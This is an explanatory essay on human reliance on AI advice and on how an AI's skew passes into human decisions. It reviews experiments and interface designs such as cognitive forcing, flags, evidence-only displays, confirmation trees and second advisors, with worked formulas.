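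The highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions and chose the right exit more often overall, so they gained more by rejecting wrong suggestions than they lost by rejecting any correct ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information but did not help, presumably because following them was also hard work. In one version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

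This fits the earlier example in which a one-minute check saved only 0.6 minutes on average. An explanation that cut the check to half a minute would make checking worthwhile.

But the researchers spread the AI's errors over mazes with short, medium and long solutions so that nobody would notice a pattern, so the result concerns scattered errors. Mazes are also unusually favourable to explanations, because a highlighted route proves that an exit is right unless it crosses a wall. A skewed rating rarely has such an obvious flaw. Suppose a hiring tool marks down applicants who have had several short jobs, and seasonal work is common in one region. "Three jobs in two years" may be true of each applicant and sound like a fair reason. Explanations of individual ratings don't reveal that applicants from one region lose most of the points.

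An explanation could expose the skew if it listed the region itself as a reason or showed how the score would change for an otherwise identical applicant from another region. The second kind is called a counterfactual explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment with 118 people, mostly without medical expertise, in which counterfactual images led to better understanding than two other kinds of explanation. They also led to more trust, which would be a drawback if the model were skewed and the explanation did not show it.

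*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. The experiments measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The combination did best, compared with either alone, on tasks where people were more accurate than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

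Explanations may work better when people find out whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same experiments. In experiments with explanations but no feedback, people with AI did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. In experiments with both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, although the true figure could be slightly below zero. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them may explain the result. Bansal and colleagues gave everyone feedback after each review, and explanations still brought no gain.

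### Judging first, waiting and asking

Many official systems show the advice before the user has formed a view. In Catalonia, the RisCanvi system estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, and officials then confirm or change its assessment without entering one of their own. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials disagree with the system only 3.2 per cent of the time, although fewer than two in ten of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend.

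In two experiments by Agudo and colleagues, participants read witness statements from simulated cases and judged whether the defendants were guilty. They saw an AI's assessment either before or after making their own judgment. Wrong assessments made people less accurate, particularly when people saw them before judging for themselves. In the first experiment, the AI was right about two defendants and wrong about the third, so participants had no repeated error to learn or detect.

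Asking for a judgment first is one form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they can see or accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three such steps in an experiment with 199 people. Participants saw photographs of meals and chose an ingredient to replace, and a substitute for it, to reduce the carbohydrates. For a quarter of the meals, the simulated AI missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing another one. Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. Those in the cognitive forcing groups had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion. Results for the three steps did not differ reliably, so the table combines them.

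| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but on the meals the AI got wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Since the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, the figures imply that people chose correctly on the rest about 40 per cent of the time without AI, 72 per cent with immediate advice and 67 per cent with cognitive forcing. Cognitive forcing therefore preserved most of the benefit of good advice, and overall accuracy was about the same as with immediate advice.

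Participants found the forcing steps more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. People who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong, so an employer who picks an interface by its user ratings might pick the wrong one. Professionals may not welcome the extra step either. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays and saw an AI's findings either at the start or after making a provisional decision. Those who decided first found the AI's advice less useful.

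Buçinca and colleagues also compared people by their need for cognition, meaning how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of people high in this trait who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2 to 11 per cent. Among people low in it, the share rose only from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be chance. But the two groups improved by similar amounts at choosing the right ingredient, from 8 to 29 per cent and from 9 to 26 per cent respectively.

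Under the transfer formula, a forcing step that makes people rely less on all advice can either reduce or increase skew. Suppose it lowers a recruiter's weight on a tool from 0.6 to 0.4. If the tool marks a region down by four points and she has no skew of her own, the skew in her ratings falls from 2.4 points to 1.6. If she already marks that region down by six points, the skew rises from 4.8 points to 5.2, because she relies more on her own judgment. In the earlier example, where the judge's errors have a spread of 20 and the advisor's a spread of 10, the same drop in weight also makes the judge less accurate unless the advisor's skew exceeds about 17 points.

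The AI's errors in the meal experiment had no consistent direction. Judging first seems to offer limited protection against errors that consistently lean one way. Participants in the face experiment by Glickman and Sharot always answered before seeing the model's answer, yet their first answers moved towards its lean over time. Working unaided first did not protect people in the tissue-sample task either. Judging first prevents the current recommendation from influencing people's first answers, but they may already have learnt the skew from earlier recommendations.

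The order of an AI's successes and failures can also affect how much people follow it. Vicente and Matute cite experiments in which people who saw an AI fail early on followed it less afterwards. An employer could begin staff training with examples of a tool's known errors, which might make staff more alert but also less willing to accept its good advice.

### Flags in place of instructions

Changing the wording of advice can have a larger effect. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and decided whether to send medical help or call the police. The instructions were to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent.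 The researchers randomly varied the men's race and religion.

Some participants also saw advice from a language model. The researchers had trained one version, on only 2,000 short sentences, to suggest the police much more often for Black or Muslim men. The advice appeared either as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). The flag group saw no flag when the model suggested medical help.

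The table shows the odds of calling the police for one group of men divided by the odds for another, so 1 means equal treatment.

| Comparison | No AI | Skewed instructions | Skewed flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, Black and white men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim men and men of no stated religion | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts, Black and white men | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
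| Non-experts, Muslim men and men of no stated religion | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Neither group treated the men reliably differently without AI, but both did when given skewed instructions. If clinicians called the police for 30 per cent of white men, odds 1.54 times as high would mean calling the police for about 40 per cent of Black men. With skewed flags, none of the differences was statistically reliable.

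The flags' advantage over instructions is clearer for religion than for race. Judging by the published margins of error, flags reliably reduced the religious gap among both clinicians and non-experts, but the reduction in the racial gap could be due to chance in either group alone.

The unskewed model also had less influence when it gave flags instead of instructions. Its instructions to call the police multiplied the odds that people did so by 2.7 among clinicians and 2.9 among non-experts. Its flags multiplied those odds by 1.6 and 1.2, though the 1.2 could be due to chance. Non-experts may therefore have avoided the skew mainly because they ignored the flags. Clinicians seem to have used flags from the unskewed model but not from the skewed one. Adam and colleagues suggest that the skewed model flagged violence so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. Flags from a model with a smaller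 skew might still have influenced them.

Few studies have tested an interface change against a consistent skew, and this one had the most encouraging result. But participants saw only eight calls, and people who work with flags for months might come to treat them as instructions, especially if managers ask why they ignored one.

### Evidence without a recommendation

An interface can also leave out the recommendation and help people examine the evidence for different answers, which is called hypothesis-driven support. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared this with ordinary recommendations by asking 290 participants to judge whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, and others explored the evidence and its uncertainty without a recommendation.

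Accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Compared with people working alone, their decision threshold was 0.19 standard deviations lower, or 0.34 lower when the recommendation came with an explanation. For people shown evidence but no recommendation, the threshold was 0.09 lower, which could be chance. People who knew more about the task were better at telling when a theme was present, but recommendations moved their thresholds just as much.

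A threshold can move without much change in accuracy. In the earlier example of scans, a doctor with a threshold of 1 calls 16 per cent of healthy scans positive and misses 16 per cent of diseased ones. If her threshold falls by 0.34, she calls 25 per cent of healthy scans positive and misses 9 per cent of diseased ones. When half the scans are diseased, her total error rate rises only from 16 to 17 per cent, so an audit of accuracy would probably not detect the change.

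It is less clear that the lower threshold did any harm in the word task. People working alone were so reluctant to say a theme was present that they probably missed many, so a lower threshold may have suited the task. The threshold with evidence alone was also fairly close to the one with a plain recommendation. People took 48.5 seconds per decision with the evidence display, compared with 28.9 with the plain recommendation.

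Benk and Miller did not build a consistent skew into their AI. Leaving out the recommendation removes the most direct way for a skew to reach the user, but a tool that selects what to show can still present more evidence for one side.

### The case for both sides

Bansal and colleagues tested a display that gave reasons for both answers. If the AI called a review positive, the display highlighted the review's most positive passages in one colour and its most negative in another. In a pilot study, people were less easily misled by the AI's mistakes than with one-sided explanations, but they also benefited less when the AI was right. In the main study, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, and fewer people found the two-sided explanations useful.

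The researchers then tried giving both sides only when the AI's confidence was in its lower half. That half contained seven of its eight errors on each set of reviews, and people agreed with the AI less often in those cases. But their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because doubting an answer is easier than finding the right one. The approach also depends on the AI having low confidence when it is wrong. A model that has learnt a consistent skew may have high confidence in its skewed answers, so users would see only one side in the cases where they most needed both.

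In Benk and Miller's experiment, another group saw a recommendation together with tools for exploring alternatives. This group's threshold was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of people working alone, about the same shift as with a plain recommendation. People may need to see the alternatives before or instead of the recommendation.

Two-sided advice seems best suited to questions with several defensible answers. In the trial with expert analysts, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives in 39 per cent of decisions, so a display with both options would at least have shown them they had a choice. Neither experiment on two-sided displays tested a question of this kind or a consistent skew. An AI that favours one method might also make a better case for it, even when told to present both.

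### Combining judgments without showing the advice

An organisation can also use an AI's judgment without showing it to the people whose judgments it combines. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues compare ordinary advice with a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person and the AI judge the case separately.
2. If they agree, their answer becomes the decision.
3. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, decides between the two.

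The researchers simulated this with ten existing datasets by pairing people who had judged the same cases without AI. The procedure was right 4.5 percentage points more often than people with AI advice. It was right 10.4 points more often when the AI was right, which was 77 per cent of the time, and 11.9 points less often when the AI was wrong.

Both results are due to the second person in the simulation, who sided with the AI 71 per cent of the time when it was right and 53 per cent when it was wrong. People who saw the AI disagree with them switched to its answer much less often, 34 per cent of the time when it was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong.

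The analysis did not separate consistent errors from scattered ones. If an AI is always wrong about one kind of case, the overall gain is a poor guide to what happens to the people affected. Let p be the share of people who judge such a case correctly on their own. The tree reaches the right answer only if both people do, so its chance of being right is p². With ordinary advice, a person must be right at first and then keep her answer. If she keeps it with probability k, the chance of a right decision is p × k. The tree therefore does better when p is greater than k, that is, when people are right alone more often than they keep a right answer after seeing wrong advice.

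On the tissue samples that the AI always mislabelled, people working alone were right about 95 per cent of the time. People who saw the AI's labels were wrong on roughly 35 per cent of these samples, while the tree would be wrong on about 10 per cent. In harder cases, where p is 0.6 and k is 0.8, the tree is right 36 per cent of the time and people with advice are right 48 per cent of the time.

The AI can also influence the outcome on questions with no correct answer, even though neither person sees its advice. The tree gives the same result as a majority vote of the two people and the AI, so the AI decides the outcome whenever they disagree. If a is the share of people who would choose one option, the pass-through is 2a(1 − a). That is 50 percentage points when people are evenly split, compared with 72 in the expert-analyst trial, and 18 points when 90 per cent of people prefer the same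 option.

If scores are numerical, an employer can average the tool's score with a rating from a recruiter who never sees the tool's score. The transfer formula still applies, but the recruiter cannot pick up the skew from the tool. In the earlier carryover example, this would leave the final score 1.6 points too low instead of 2.1. If an audit reveals the skew, the employer can subtract it from every score, which is more reliable than asking each recruiter to correct for it.

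Hiding the advice has drawbacks too. In the ten datasets, the tree needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases. Staff also lose the chance to learn from an accurate advisor.

### A second advisor

Another option is to show users two tools with different leans. If the weights on the tools are v and w, then

final skew = (1 − v − w) × own skew + v × first tool's skew + w × second tool's skew

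People give other opinions roughly the same total weight however many there are. Suppose a recruiter with no skew of her own splits a weight of 0.4 equally between two tools. If one tool marks candidates from one region down by four points and the other has no skew, her ratings of those candidates are 0.8 points too low, compared with 1.6 if she used the first tool alone. If the second tool marks them up by four points, the two skews cancel. If both tools mark them down by four points, her ratings are still 1.6 points too low.

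Two tools with the same skew could increase the skew that a sensible user accepts. In the earlier example, the advisor's errors have a spread of 10 and a skew of 10, and the judge's own errors have a spread of 20. The best weight on that advisor is 0.67, which leaves 6.7 points of skew. Averaging it with another advisor of the same kind reduces the noise but not the skew, so the best weight rises to 0.73 and 7.3 points of skew remain. The judge's mean squared error still falls, from 133 to 109. If the second advisor had a skew of 10 in the opposite direction, no skew would remain and the error could fall to 44.

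These figures come from the formula, but people may not weight the two tools equally, since they tend to favour an advisor that shares their leaning.

The second tool also needs to be different from the first. An agent with no assigned side chose the same options in 91 per cent of runs on the analysts' task, so asking it again would rarely give a different answer. But the two OpenAI models in the pension experiment recommended very different portfolios, so even models from one company can have different skews.

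An employer can also look for a skew by comparing two tools' scores before any recruiter sees them. If each tool has independent noise with a spread of 10 points, and only one marks applicants from the region down by four points, the difference between their scores has a spread of about 14 points. After about 50 applications from the region, the average difference would be two standard errors from zero. Comparing the skewed tool with a recruiter's own, noisier ratings would take about 125 applications. The employer would still have to find out which tool was skewed.
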